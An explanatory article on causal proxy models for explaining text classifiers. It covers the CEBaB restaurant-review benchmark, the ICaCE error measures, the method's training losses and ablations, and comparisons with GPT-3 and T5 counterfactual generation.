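# Causal Proxy Models for concept-based explanations of text classifiers

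## Measuring how a concept changes a text classifier's prediction

A causal proxy model is a neural network used to explain another neural network. It learns to copy what a text classifier predicts, and also what that classifier would predict if one property of the text, such as its opinion of a restaurant's service, were different. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and a version of the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. The method relies on an earlier way of measuring how much a single property affects a classifier's prediction.

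A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as ratings from one to five stars. Given the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," it returns an output vector of five numbers, one per star rating, that add up to one like probabilities. To produce this output, the network computes many other lists of numbers, layer by layer, called hidden states. Someone with access to the network can print all the hidden states and still not know whether the rude waiter lowered the predicted rating by a star.

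A causal explanation addresses the narrower question of how the five numbers would change if the service had been good and everything else had stayed the same. Changing one thing from outside while leaving the rest alone is called an intervention. Researchers can intervene on the text by rewriting it, or inside the network by overwriting part of a hidden state.

Correlations in the data are a poor substitute, as Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) showed with pictures of coloured bars in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers swapped only the colour. Yet TCAV, a popular explanation method that looks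 for a concept's direction in the hidden states, gave colour an importance score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues proposed measuring the causal concept effect instead, which is the classifier's average output when an intervention sets the concept to one value, minus its average output when an intervention sets it to another. For a bar, the intervention means redrawing the picture in a different colour, which is easier than changing a concept in a restaurant review.

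### The causal model of a review

To define "everything else the same" for a review, Wu and colleagues start from a simple causal model of how reviews are written. A variable U represents the diner's experience. It affects the text only through a set of concepts, C₁ to Cₖ, which for restaurant reviews are the opinions on food, service, ambiance and noise. A second variable, V, represents the circumstances of the writing. The concepts and V together produce the text, which is the input to the explained model, N, the trained classifier whose predictions need explaining.

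This is a strong simplification. The four verdicts leave out details such as whether the diner ate lobster or pasta, so those details have to count as part of V.

The model defines the counterfactual text as the review that would have resulted from the same U and V if one concept had taken another value. Nobody can observe that text, a difficulty statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) describe it for experiments in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, where each subject's outcome can be observed with the treatment or without it, but never both. A neural network is deterministic and open to inspection, and it can process any text, but the input is missing because we don't have the review this diner would have written that evening if the waiter had been friendly.

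### Approximate counterfactuals

Wu and colleagues therefore use real texts in place of the missing ones. They use two kinds of these approximate counterfactuals. A human-created counterfactual is an annotator's edit of the original review. If the annotator changed the lobster review to make the service good, it might read "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."

A sampled counterfactual is another diner's review that matches the original on every concept but one. Here it would be any review that praises the food, the ambiance and the service and does not mention noise. It may be about a different kind of restaurant in another state and be three times as long. Sampling is easy, though, when reviews come with ratings for each concept, as those on the booking site OpenTable do. Wu and colleagues used their training data to build 19,684 pairs with human edits and 74,574 by sampling,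 the latter from just 1,755 texts.

### The CEBaB benchmark

The edits come from CEBaB, the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark, which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built to compare explanation methods against measured effects. Four of the five people who developed the causal proxy model also worked on CEBaB. The benchmark starts with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants, all written in 2010, and expands them to 15,089 texts by editing. Each of the four concepts can be positive, negative or unknown, with "unknown" meaning that the text gives no verdict on it.

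According to the datasheet that Abraham and colleagues published with the data, they commissioned the edits and labels on Amazon's crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk between 31 January and 24 February 2022. Workers received a review and a goal, such as making the food negative or hiding any opinion of the service, and were told to keep everything else constant. They earned 25 cents per edit. In later rounds to check the results, five workers judged whether a text was positive, negative or unclear on a given concept, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label counts as the majority label if at least three of the five chose it.

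The majority label matched the goal of the edit in 99% of cases, and 88% of the texts have a majority star rating. Some texts have no label for some concepts; workers labelled 14,065 texts for food but only 9,541 for noise. For example, the first record on Abraham and colleagues' project page is a complaint about an overbooked restaurant. It has five votes for negative service and a four-to-one vote for unknown noise, but no labels for food or ambiance.

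An edit can also match its goal while changing other parts of the review, and many edits were substantial rewrites. In 176 cases, the same review was edited twice with the same goal, and Abraham and colleagues found that most of these pairs ended up within one star of each other. An edit is therefore a noisy sample of the missing text, and later work has questioned how well such edits serve as ground truth.

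The team kept each original review in the same split as its edited versions, so that no explanation method is trained on another version of a test review. They also moved any group containing a text without a majority label into the training set, so that every test text has a majority label.

### The individual causal concept effect and its error

With a pair of texts in hand, the measurement is a subtraction. Let x be the original review and x′ the version in which one concept has changed. The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, is estimated as

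ICaCE(x, x′) = N(x′) − N(x),

the explained model's output vector for the edited text minus its output vector for the original. In theory the quantity is an average over all the texts that the same experience could have produced with the concept changed. In practice one edit takes the place of that average.

Goyal's team measured average effects, but Abraham and colleagues chose individual effects because they think the most practical question is why a model gave a particular output for an actual input. Averages are still useful for checking the classifier. Changing the food sentiment from negative to positive raised the workers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the predictions of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. The classifier gave service more weight than people did, and a good explanation of the classifier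 has to reproduce the 1.42 figure.

An explanation method does not get to see x′. It receives the original review and, in some cases, a description of the change, and it returns a predicted effect E(x, C → c′), where c′ is the new value of concept C. Its ICaCE error is the average distance between measured and predicted effects over all pairs in the test data D:

ICaCE error = (1/|D|) Σ Dist( N(x′) − N(x), E(x, C → c′) ).

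Lower is better. Abraham and colleagues report the error under three distances:

- L2 is the ordinary length of the difference between the two effect vectors. It is sensitive to direction and size.
- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It ignores size: 0 means the same direction and 1 a right angle.
- The difference of norms subtracts the length of one vector from the length of the other and drops the sign. It ignores direction.

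Suppose a classifier's output for the lobster review, from one star to five, is (0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25, 0.05), and its output for an edited version that calls the lobster terrible is (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.07, 0.03). The measured effect is the difference, (0.35, 0.20, −0.35, −0.18, −0.02). Probability has moved mostly from three and four stars to one and two. Suppose also that an explanation method predicts an effect of (0.25, 0.15, −0.25, −0.12, −0.03).

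The measured and predicted effects differ by (0.10, 0.05, −0.10, −0.06, 0.01), a vector whose length, about 0.16, is the L2 distance. The cosine distance is about 0.001. The measured effect has length 0.56 and the predicted one 0.40, so the difference of norms is also about 0.16. The method predicted the direction of the change almost exactly but underestimated its size. The L2 distance alone would not distinguish this from an error in direction.

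### Two baselines and the results of 2022

Abraham and colleagues included a deliberately naive matching baseline, listed in their tables as "Approx". It uses a separate classifier to predict the review's four concept labels, changes the label in question, and looks up another original review with the resulting combination. It then runs the model being explained on both reviews and subtracts one output from the other. This baseline uses the same idea as the sampled counterfactual, but applies it at the time of explanation.

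S-Learner comes from the statistics of treatment effects. Künzel and colleagues use the name for any method that fits a single model (hence the "S") to predict the outcome, with the treatment as an ordinary input. The estimated effect is the change in the prediction when only the treatment input flips. In the version for reviews, a logistic regression learns to predict the explained model's output from the four concept labels alone. The effect of changing service from negative to positive is the regression's prediction with the positive label minus its prediction with the negative one. Since the regression doesn't use the wording, two reviews with the same predicted labels always get the same explanation.

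The scores below are Abraham and colleagues' ICaCE errors for the BERT classifier with five star classes.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random probability vectors | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching baseline | Looks up a review with the desired labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Changes one label in a regression on concept labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
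| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for texts with the old and new value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Projects the concept out of the hidden state | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Trains a copy of the language model to lose the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along the concept's direction | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the output among the concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

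The matching baseline has the lowest error on size and is within 0.02 of the best on direction. Most of the published methods do worse on both, and two of them do no better on direction than random vectors. Abraham and colleagues call the result starkly negative.

The results are less clear under L2. S-Learner has the lowest L2 error on all four classifiers tested with five classes, and on an LSTM, an older type of network, the matching baseline's error of 0.86 is higher than those of five published methods. This is probably partly because a looked-up review differs from the original in much besides the target concept. L2 penalizes all of these differences, but it only lightly penalizes a method that predicts hardly any change. A method that always predicted zero would have an error equal to the average size of the true effect under both L2 and the difference of norms. TCAV's errors of 0.82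 and 0.78 are close to this pattern.

The methods also did not all have the same information. The matching baseline and S-Learner receive the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four concepts, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP receive neither. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept from the text, so they were not designed to estimate the effect of changing service from rude to friendly. Abraham and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this difference in information.

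CEBaB's training split contains thousands of edited reviews alongside their originals. Unlike the methods in the table, causal proxy models learn from these pairs.

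## How a causal proxy model is trained and used

A causal proxy model P starts as an exact copy of N, the model it explains. It is then trained to predict what N would output if one concept in the review were different. N's weights stay frozen, and N only supplies the outputs that P has to match.

Wu and colleagues built two variants of the proxy. The input-based variant, CPM-IN, receives the change as a special token added to the text. The hidden-state variant, CPM-HI, receives only the text, and the researchers signal the change by overwriting part of its hidden state.

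### Copying the ordinary output

Both variants have to reproduce N's output on the original review x. The loss for this is

L_mimic = CE( N(x), P(x) ).

CE is the smoothed cross-entropy, a common loss for training one network to imitate another. It is lowest when P's five probabilities equal N's. Before comparing the two outputs, it flattens them by dividing the scores behind the probabilities by a "temperature", here 2. This is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one, so (0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25, 0.05) becomes (0.11, 0.19, 0.35, 0.24, 0.11). Flattening gives the less likely ratings more weight, so P has to match the whole output, not just the top rating.

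P starts as a copy of N, so this loss is already near its minimum when training begins. It is meant to keep P's ordinary predictions stable while a second loss alters how P responds to a concept change.

### The input-based proxy

For CPM-IN, every possible change has its own new token, such as one for "service becomes positive". Four concepts with three values each make twelve tokens. Each starts as a random vector and acquires its meaning during training. If x′ is the approximate counterfactual for x, and t is the token for the change, the second loss is

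L_IN = CE( N(x′), P(x; t) ),

where "x; t" is the original text with the token appended. P reads the review with the rude waiter, followed by the token for good service, and has to produce the output that N gives for the review with the friendly waiter. The token names only the new value, so P must work out from the text what the service was like before. Training minimizes L_mimic + 3 L_IN.

### The hidden-state proxy

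CPM-HI relies on interchange interventions, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned into a training method. In an interchange intervention, the network processes one text, the source input, and the researcher records some of the network's hidden values. The network then processes another text, the base input, but the researcher replaces the same hidden values with the recorded ones and lets the computation continue. This can put the network in a state that no single input would produce.

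Wu and colleagues assign each concept C its own part of the hidden state, the intervention site H_C. With s as the source input, the second loss is

L_HI = CE( N(x′), P with H_C ← H_C(s), run on x ).

The source can be any training review in which the concept has the new value. Take three short reviews, of which the first two are the lobster review from Abraham and colleagues and its edit, and the third is invented:

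- Base: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter."
- Approximate counterfactual: "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."
- Source: "Bland soup in a gloomy room, but our waitress was charming."

For a proxy of BERT, one training step on these reviews goes as follows.

1. N reads the approximate counterfactual. Its output, probably four or five stars, is the target.
2. P reads the source. The training program records the 192 numbers that make up the service site in layer 10.
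3. P reads the base. At layer 10, the program replaces the 192 service numbers with those from the source, and layers 11 and 12 finish the computation.
4. The program compares P's output with the target and adjusts P's weights to reduce the difference.

In this step, N does not receive the source as input, nor does P receive the counterfactual. But training also uses each pair in reverse, so at other times P receives the friendly-waiter review as its base and must predict N's output for the rude-waiter review.

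### Why the concept ends up in the site

The base review describes a rude waiter, and only the 192 replaced numbers indicate that the service should now be good. To match the target, P has to store whether the service was good in those numbers when it processes the source, and use them when it computes the rating. It also has to ignore any trace of the rude waiter in the rest of the hidden state. The 192 numbers should contain little else from the source, because information about the bland soup or the gloomy room would pull the rating below the target.

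Training can work on all of this together because, as Geiger and colleagues describe, the error signal splits at the site on its way back from the output. One part continues through the computation for the base and the other through the computation for the source, so the layers below the site get two updates, one for what they store about each text.

The training signal is clearest when the source also differs from the base on all the other concepts, as it does here on food and ambiance. Wu and colleagues do not require this when they sample sources. They write that the procedure forces the proxy to store all the causally relevant information about the concept in the site, but a real proxy does this only approximately because its training is imperfect.

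In BERT, information can also reach the output without passing through the site. BERT keeps a separate vector of 768 numbers for each piece of the text at each of its 12 layers. The sites all lie in one of these vectors, which belongs to a marker at the start of the text. The swap doesn't change the vectors for "rude" and "waiter", so layers 11 and 12 can still use them, and P has to learn not to.

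### The size and place of the sites

In the three Transformer models, each concept's site is a slice of 192 numbers from a 768-number vector. The vector comes from layer 10 in BERT, layer 8 in RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and layer 12 in GPT-2, where Wu and colleagues use the last token's vector. The four concepts' slices fill the whole vector, leaving no dimensions for other information.

Other things can also affect a rating, such as the price or a ruined birthday. Information about them has to share a slice with one of the concepts or reach the output through the vectors of other words. In GPT-2 it has to share a slice, because no layer follows the site and the final classification step uses only the vector containing the slices. If the price ends up in the service slice, swapping the service also swaps in the price from the source review. The LSTM has a little more room for other information,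 because its sentence vector has 300 numbers and its four sites use 64 each, leaving 44 that belong to no concept.

Wu and colleagues chose these sites by trying layers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 and widths from 1 to 192. Deeper sites tended to work better, but for BERT and RoBERTa the last layer did slightly worse than the best earlier one. Wu and colleagues suggest that having a few layers after the site helps the network process the swapped information. Wider sites also worked better in the Transformers, with diminishing gains. In the LSTM, a width of 64 worked best, and a width of 75, which fills the whole vector, did worse.

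They made these comparisons on the test set and used the best settings for their main results. The reported errors are therefore somewhat too low, although choosing among a few layers and widths is unlikely to explain a large improvement.

### The concept-classification loss

CPM-HI has one more loss. A small additional network reads each site and tries to predict the concept's label:

L_class = Σ CE( MLP(H_C(x)), c ),

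where MLP is the small network, c is the label that crowdworkers gave the concept, and the sum runs over the four concepts. The error also changes P's own weights, so P learns to make the service label readable from the service site. Geiger and colleagues had found that a loss of this kind improved interchange intervention training. The total for CPM-HI is L_mimic + L_class + 3 L_HI.

### Human-created and sampled training pairs

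Wu and colleagues trained separate proxies on the human-created pairs and on the sampled ones. The human-created pairs use all 11,728 texts in CEBaB's training split. The explained models were trained on only 1,755 of these, one from each group of related edits, because Abraham and colleagues did not want them to learn concept effects by comparing versions of the same review. A proxy trained on the human-created pairs therefore uses nearly seven times as many texts as the model it explains. The sampled pairs contain only texts that the explained model was trained on.

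The proxy also learns different things from the two kinds of pairs. A human edit usually keeps some of the original's wording and details, so N's output for the edit depends on more than the concept labels. In a sampled pair, only the concept labels link the two reviews. P minimizes the loss by predicting the average of the possible targets, which for sampled pairs is roughly N's average output over all reviews with the desired four labels, however the original review is worded. The ideal proxy for this loss would be a smoother version of the matching baseline.

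Wu and colleagues partly counter this with "null effect pairs", in which the counterfactual is the original review itself, so P's prediction must stay the same. In CPM-HI, if a review complains about a rude waiter, the predicted rating must not change when the site's activations are replaced with those from a different review that is equally negative about service.

### Explaining a new review

Once training is over, neither variant needs a counterfactual text. CPM-IN estimates the effect of a change as

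E(x, C → c′) = P(x; t) − N(x),

and CPM-HI estimates it as

E(x, C → c′) = P with H_C ← H_C(s), run on x, − N(x).

In both cases, the second term is N's real output for the review, and only the first is an estimate. To estimate how much a rude waiter lowered the predicted rating, a user of CPM-IN appends the token for positive service to the review and runs P once. A user of CPM-HI picks a training review with positive service as the source, copies the activations at its service site into P's computation for the new review, and reads the output. CPM-HI therefore needs a set of labeled reviews, and its estimate can vary with the review picked.

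CPM-HI's error depends heavily on the choice of source. With RoBERTa and human-created pairs, its L2 error is 0.47 when the source has the right label and 0.72 when the source is a random training review. This increase is expected, because a random source often has the wrong label for service, and it confirms that P's output depends on what is in the site. When Wu and colleagues picked sources by the labels that the small classification network predicted, the error was 0.44. The reviews that sources are drawn from therefore don't need human labels, although the training does.

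### Which parts of the training matter

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of CPM-HI to see what each contributed. The table gives their results for BERT with human-created pairs. Macro-F1 measures how well P predicts the actual star ratings, averaged over the five classes. It ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Version of CPM-HI | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
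| Full training | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Without the classification loss | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Without the interchange loss | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random weights | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| N itself, without further training | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The classification loss improves L2 by only 0.02, which is no larger than the variation between training runs, though all four types of network improve by the same amount.

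Without the interchange loss, the method loses nearly all of its advantage. The classification loss still trains P to make the service label readable from the service site, but swapping that site predicts the effect of better service poorly. This is because a concept can be easy to read from a hidden state that the network hardly uses for its prediction. The interchange loss trains P to make its prediction depend on the concept information stored at the site.

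The last row gives the results of swapping the same 192 numbers in N itself. The L2 error and the difference of norms are both close to those of a method that always predicts no effect. N was never trained to encode the service label in these numbers, so replacing them hardly changes its output.

The row for random weights is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues describe it only as CPM-HI with randomly initialized weights and don't say whether they trained it afterwards. A classifier that gives every review the same rating has a macro-F1 of 0.08 if a quarter of the reviews have that rating. The score therefore suggests an untrained network, though a network that learned during training to give every review the same rating could produce it too.

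ecosyste.ms' *Causal-Proxy-Model* (2022), a catalogue entry for the released code, reproduces the training instructions. The command for CPM-HI starts from a saved copy of N, with the same loss weights, layer and width as in the paper, and the instructions include no command for a random start. The row is thus weak evidence on whether a proxy has to start from N's weights.

The random network's result exposes a weakness of the cosine measure. Its cosine distance of 0.52 is better than the 0.59 of the best earlier method on BERT, even though the network can barely rate a review. If the network's output is almost the same for every text, its predicted effect is roughly a constant minus N(x). The true effect is N(x′) minus N(x). Both contain −N(x), so they point in roughly similar directions even when the network has no information about the concept.

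### Access to the explained model

Wu and colleagues call N a black box, which usually means that users can see only a model's inputs and outputs. But their proxies start from N's architecture and weights. A company that offers a classifier only through a web service would have to share the model before anyone else could build a proxy this way. S-Learner and the matching baseline don't require this access.

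The losses use only N's outputs, so an outsider could in principle start from the public version of BERT, send the reviews and their edits to the web service, and train a proxy on the outputs it returns. This proxy would first have to learn the rating task, which a copy of N already performs. None of the reported ablations tests this, so it is unknown how much less accurate the proxy would be.

### Human-written pairs in the sampled condition

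The second limitation concerns the proxies trained on sampled pairs, which are meant for cases where nobody has written any edits. Training runs for at most 30 passes through the data and stops early after 20 checks without improvement in the cosine error on CEBaB's development set. The program checks this error every 10 steps for CPM-HI and every 50 for CPM-IN.

The development set contains human-written counterfactuals in both conditions, because Wu and colleagues changed only the training split. Human edits therefore helped to select the final version of the "sampled" proxies too. These edits never contribute to the weight updates, and they probably influence the proxies much less than the training pairs do. Someone who had only reviews and ratings would need a different stopping rule, such as the error on sampled pairs held back from training. Wu and colleagues do not report results for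 such a rule.

Stopping training when the cosine error is lowest also gives worse results on the other measures. In a CPM-HI run for BERT, the L2 error and the difference of norms were still falling when the cosine error reached its lowest point.

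## How well the proxies predict concept effects

On CEBaB, both variants of the proxy predict concept effects more accurately than the methods in the original benchmark study, and the kind of training pair affects accuracy more than the choice of variant. Wu and colleagues built proxies for four classifiers, based on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM. The table gives their ICaCE errors on the test set, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. "Best earlier" is the lowest error in each row from any method in the original study, so the column includes results from several methods. The GPT-3 columns give the errors for a rival method in which a language model rewrites the review.

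| Model | Distance | Best earlier | GPT-3, sampled | CPM-IN, sampled | CPM-HI, sampled | S-Learner, human | GPT-3, human | CPM-IN, human | CPM-HI, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | L2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| | Norms | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
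| RoBERTa | L2 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Cosine | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| | Norms | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | L2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| | Norms | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
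| LSTM | L2 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| | Cosine | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| | Norms | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

With sampled pairs, the L2 error for BERT falls from 0.74 to 0.63 for CPM-IN and 0.60 for CPM-HI. With human-created pairs, it falls to 0.45 for both. Always predicting no change would give an error of about 0.8, judging by the methods that nearly do so. The best proxies for BERT are therefore still off by more than half the size of a typical effect. Some of that error is unavoidable, because two workers given the same goal edit a review differently.

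The proxy has lower error than the best earlier result in 47 of the table's 48 comparisons, though Wu and colleagues write that both variants beat it in every setting "by a large margin". In the other comparison, CPM-HI on RoBERTa with sampled pairs ties the earlier best of 0.45 on the difference of norms. CPM-IN improves on that figure by just 0.03.

The paper describes CPM-HI as slightly better than CPM-IN with sampled pairs and slightly worse with human-created ones, but for RoBERTa CPM-HI is slightly worse with both. With human-created pairs, the two variants differ by at most 0.04, and CPM-HI's standard deviation across runs reaches 0.05, so three runs are too few to rank them on the Transformers.

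### Extra data or a better training signal

The proxies trained on human-created pairs had far more training text than the earlier methods. To check whether this explains their better results, Wu and colleagues trained S-Learner, the regression on concept labels, on the same texts. Its L2 error for BERT fell from 0.74 to 0.73. They conclude that the proxies do better mainly because they learn directly from N's output on the counterfactual.

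That conclusion is probably right, but S-Learner is a weak test of it. A logistic regression on four labels has so little to learn that 1,755 texts may already be enough, and it doesn't use the pairing of texts. Its failure to improve therefore doesn't show whether a large network would have improved from the extra text alone. The ablation of CPM-HI is better evidence, because the network without the interchange loss trained on the same texts and still did poorly.

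Pairs are also of little use to a method that predicts the same effect for every review. Wu and colleagues averaged N's measured effect over all the human-created training pairs with a given change, such as food from positive to negative, and predicted that average each time. The L2 error for BERT was 0.80, probably because the effect depends on the review's original rating. Bad food might move one review from five stars to three and another from three stars to one, and the average change in N's class probabilities would match neither. A proxy takes the review as input, so it can adjust its prediction.

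### Asking GPT-3 to write the counterfactual

A more direct method uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues gave it a prompt containing some training pairs as examples, a test review and the desired change, and had it write the missing text. They then ran N on both the new text and the original review, and subtracted the original's output from the new one's. This method needs no training and no access to N's weights.

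With human-created examples, GPT-3 ties the proxies on L2 for BERT and is within 0.03 of the better proxy on every distance for the three Transformers. For the LSTM, it beats both proxies on all three distances, with an L2 error of 0.49, compared with 0.52 and 0.54 for the proxies. The proxies therefore do much better than earlier methods, but not better than every alternative available in 2022.

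GPT-3 is much less accurate when its prompt uses sampled examples. Its L2 error is 0.71 for BERT, and it does worse than the best earlier method for GPT-2 and the LSTM. Each example in the prompt shows a review followed by a different diner's review, so the examples do little to demonstrate that an edit should preserve the details of the original text. The proxies have lower L2 and cosine errors than GPT-3 on all four classifiers in this setting, and Wu and colleagues infer that the proxies are more robust to poor counterfactuals.

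The results for the difference of norms don't fit that account. With sampled examples, GPT-3 has the lowest error on this measure for BERT (0.35) and RoBERTa (0.36), and it ties CPM-HI on the LSTM. This may be because GPT-3 always gives N a complete review, and even if it is the wrong one, N's prediction is as confident as for any other review. A proxy trained on sampled pairs predicts something closer to an average, which is less confident, so the effects it estimates tend to be too small.

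Wu and colleagues also note that calling GPT-3 for each explanation is slow and expensive. A proxy needs only one pass through a network the size of N, though CPM-HI needs a second pass for the source review. This difference matters much more when explaining millions of ratings than when checking a few hundred.

### A random review as a check on the cosine distance

One of the additional baselines should be useless. It picks a training review at random, runs N on it, and subtracts N's output for the original review. For BERT, its cosine distance is 0.53, better than the 0.59 of the best earlier method. It also beats the best earlier method on each of the other three classifiers.

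The cause is the shared −N(x) term, which also made the network with random weights look better than it was. The proxies and GPT-3 benefit from this term too, but S-Learner doesn't, because its estimate doesn't contain it. For BERT, CPM-HI improves on the random review's cosine distance of 0.53 by 0.08 with sampled pairs and by 0.17 with human-created ones. GPT-3 with sampled examples improves on it by only 0.02.

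Oddly, the matching baseline scores 0.60, so choosing a review with the right labels gives a worse direction than choosing one at random. This could be because, when N rates the matched review almost the same as the original, the difference between the two outputs is tiny and its direction is mostly noise.

L2 is more reliable here. The random review's L2 error for BERT is 0.84, well above the earlier best of 0.74, so the shared term does not explain the proxies' gains on L2.

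### Using the proxy in place of the classifier

Since a proxy also learns to copy N's ordinary predictions, Wu and colleagues suggest deploying it instead of N, so that one network both rates the reviews and explains its ratings. This would only be attractive if the proxy rated reviews as well as N does. For BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, every proxy's macro-F1 is within 0.03 of N's, and CPM-HI scores slightly higher than N on GPT-2. Some gaps are larger for the LSTM, where N scores 0.60 but CPM-IN with human-created pairs scores 0.54 and CPM-HI with sampled pairs scores 0.56.

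To test how well the proxies explain themselves, Wu and colleagues compute the true effect with P instead of N, as P's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. In each cell below, the first number is the L2 error when the proxy explains N, and the second is the error when it explains itself.

| Model | CPM-IN, sampled | CPM-HI, sampled | CPM-IN, human | CPM-HI, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
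| BERT | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.47 → 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.41 | 0.41 → 0.38 | 0.41 → 0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.42 |

CPM-HI improves on N in every row. Wu and colleagues write that CPM-IN does too, but with sampled pairs its errors match N's to two decimals for all four classifiers and all three distances. Its macro-F1 scores are also identical to N's, so its ordinary outputs may have hardly changed from N's during training. With human-created pairs, CPM-IN has a lower L2 distance than N for every classifier, but its cosine distance for the LSTM is higher (0.50 versus 0.45).

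CPM-HI's improvement may be partly because P's ratings are less confident than N's, which would make its effects, and the errors in predicting them, smaller. For BERT with sampled pairs, the L2 error falls by 0.08 while the cosine distance stays at 0.45, as one would expect if only the sizes of the effects had changed. With human-created pairs, the cosine distance falls too, from 0.36 to 0.30, so there the proxy also predicts the direction of its own effects better.

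Replacing N changes which model the explanation is about, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to know why the existing classifier gave a review two stars last month. It could still suit a company choosing its next classifier.

### One explainer for many classifiers

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) calls the proxies effective but considers it "a major disadvantage" that each explained model needs a separate proxy. The human-written pairs can be reused, but the training has to be repeated. The proxy is also as large as the model it copies, so training one for a classifier built on a language model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute.

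Their alternative is to produce the counterfactual text itself, which then works for any classifier. They tried ChatGPT with and without examples, and also T5, a much smaller language model that they trained on CEBaB's human edits. As a cheaper option, they trained a network to represent reviews so that a review lies close to good substitutes for its counterfactual, and looked up the nearest one. Looking up a match was up to 1,000 times faster than generating a text. These are their errors for BERT:

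| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits, one rewrite | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| T5 trained on human edits, average of ten | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT with three examples, one rewrite | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT without examples, one rewrite | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Learned matching, one match | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Learned matching, average of ten | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
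| Matching baseline, one match | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Random match | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

T5 learned from the same kind of edits as the best proxies, and its errors are slightly lower than theirs even with one rewrite. However, Gat and colleagues did not run the proxies, and they trained their own classifiers and gave each of the 24 possible concept changes equal weight. The matching baseline has an L2 error of 0.81 for BERT in both studies, which suggests that their error scales are close. But random reviews have an L2 error of 0.96 in Gat and colleagues' tests and 0.84 in Wu and colleagues', and a cosine distance of 0.62 instead of 0.53. Gat and colleagues drew them only from reviews with the desired new value, which should have made them better, so something else in the set-up probably caused the difference. A gap of 0.03 between T5 and a proxy is too small to interpret across the two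 studies.

Averaging over ten texts lowered the mean error of every method tested. A user of CPM-HI could similarly run it with ten source reviews and average the outputs, which might reduce the variation from the choice of source.

The case for a proxy is therefore strongest when someone needs many explanations of one fixed classifier. A text generator such as T5 has advantages for comparing several classifiers, because people can reuse each rewritten review and read it to check whether anything besides the service has changed.

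### A rerun with hidden concepts

Wu and colleagues assume that the four labeled concepts are the only ones that matter. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) tested what happens when some labels are missing by retraining CPM-IN on CEBaB with one or two of the four concepts hidden, for classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-3. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun the proxies.

Their own method, MCCE, extends S-Learner. It fits a linear model to N's outputs using the visible concept labels and additional numbers computed from the text. It constructs these numbers to be uncorrelated with the visible labels, so they can stand in for whatever the labels leave out. MCCE doesn't learn from counterfactual pairs.

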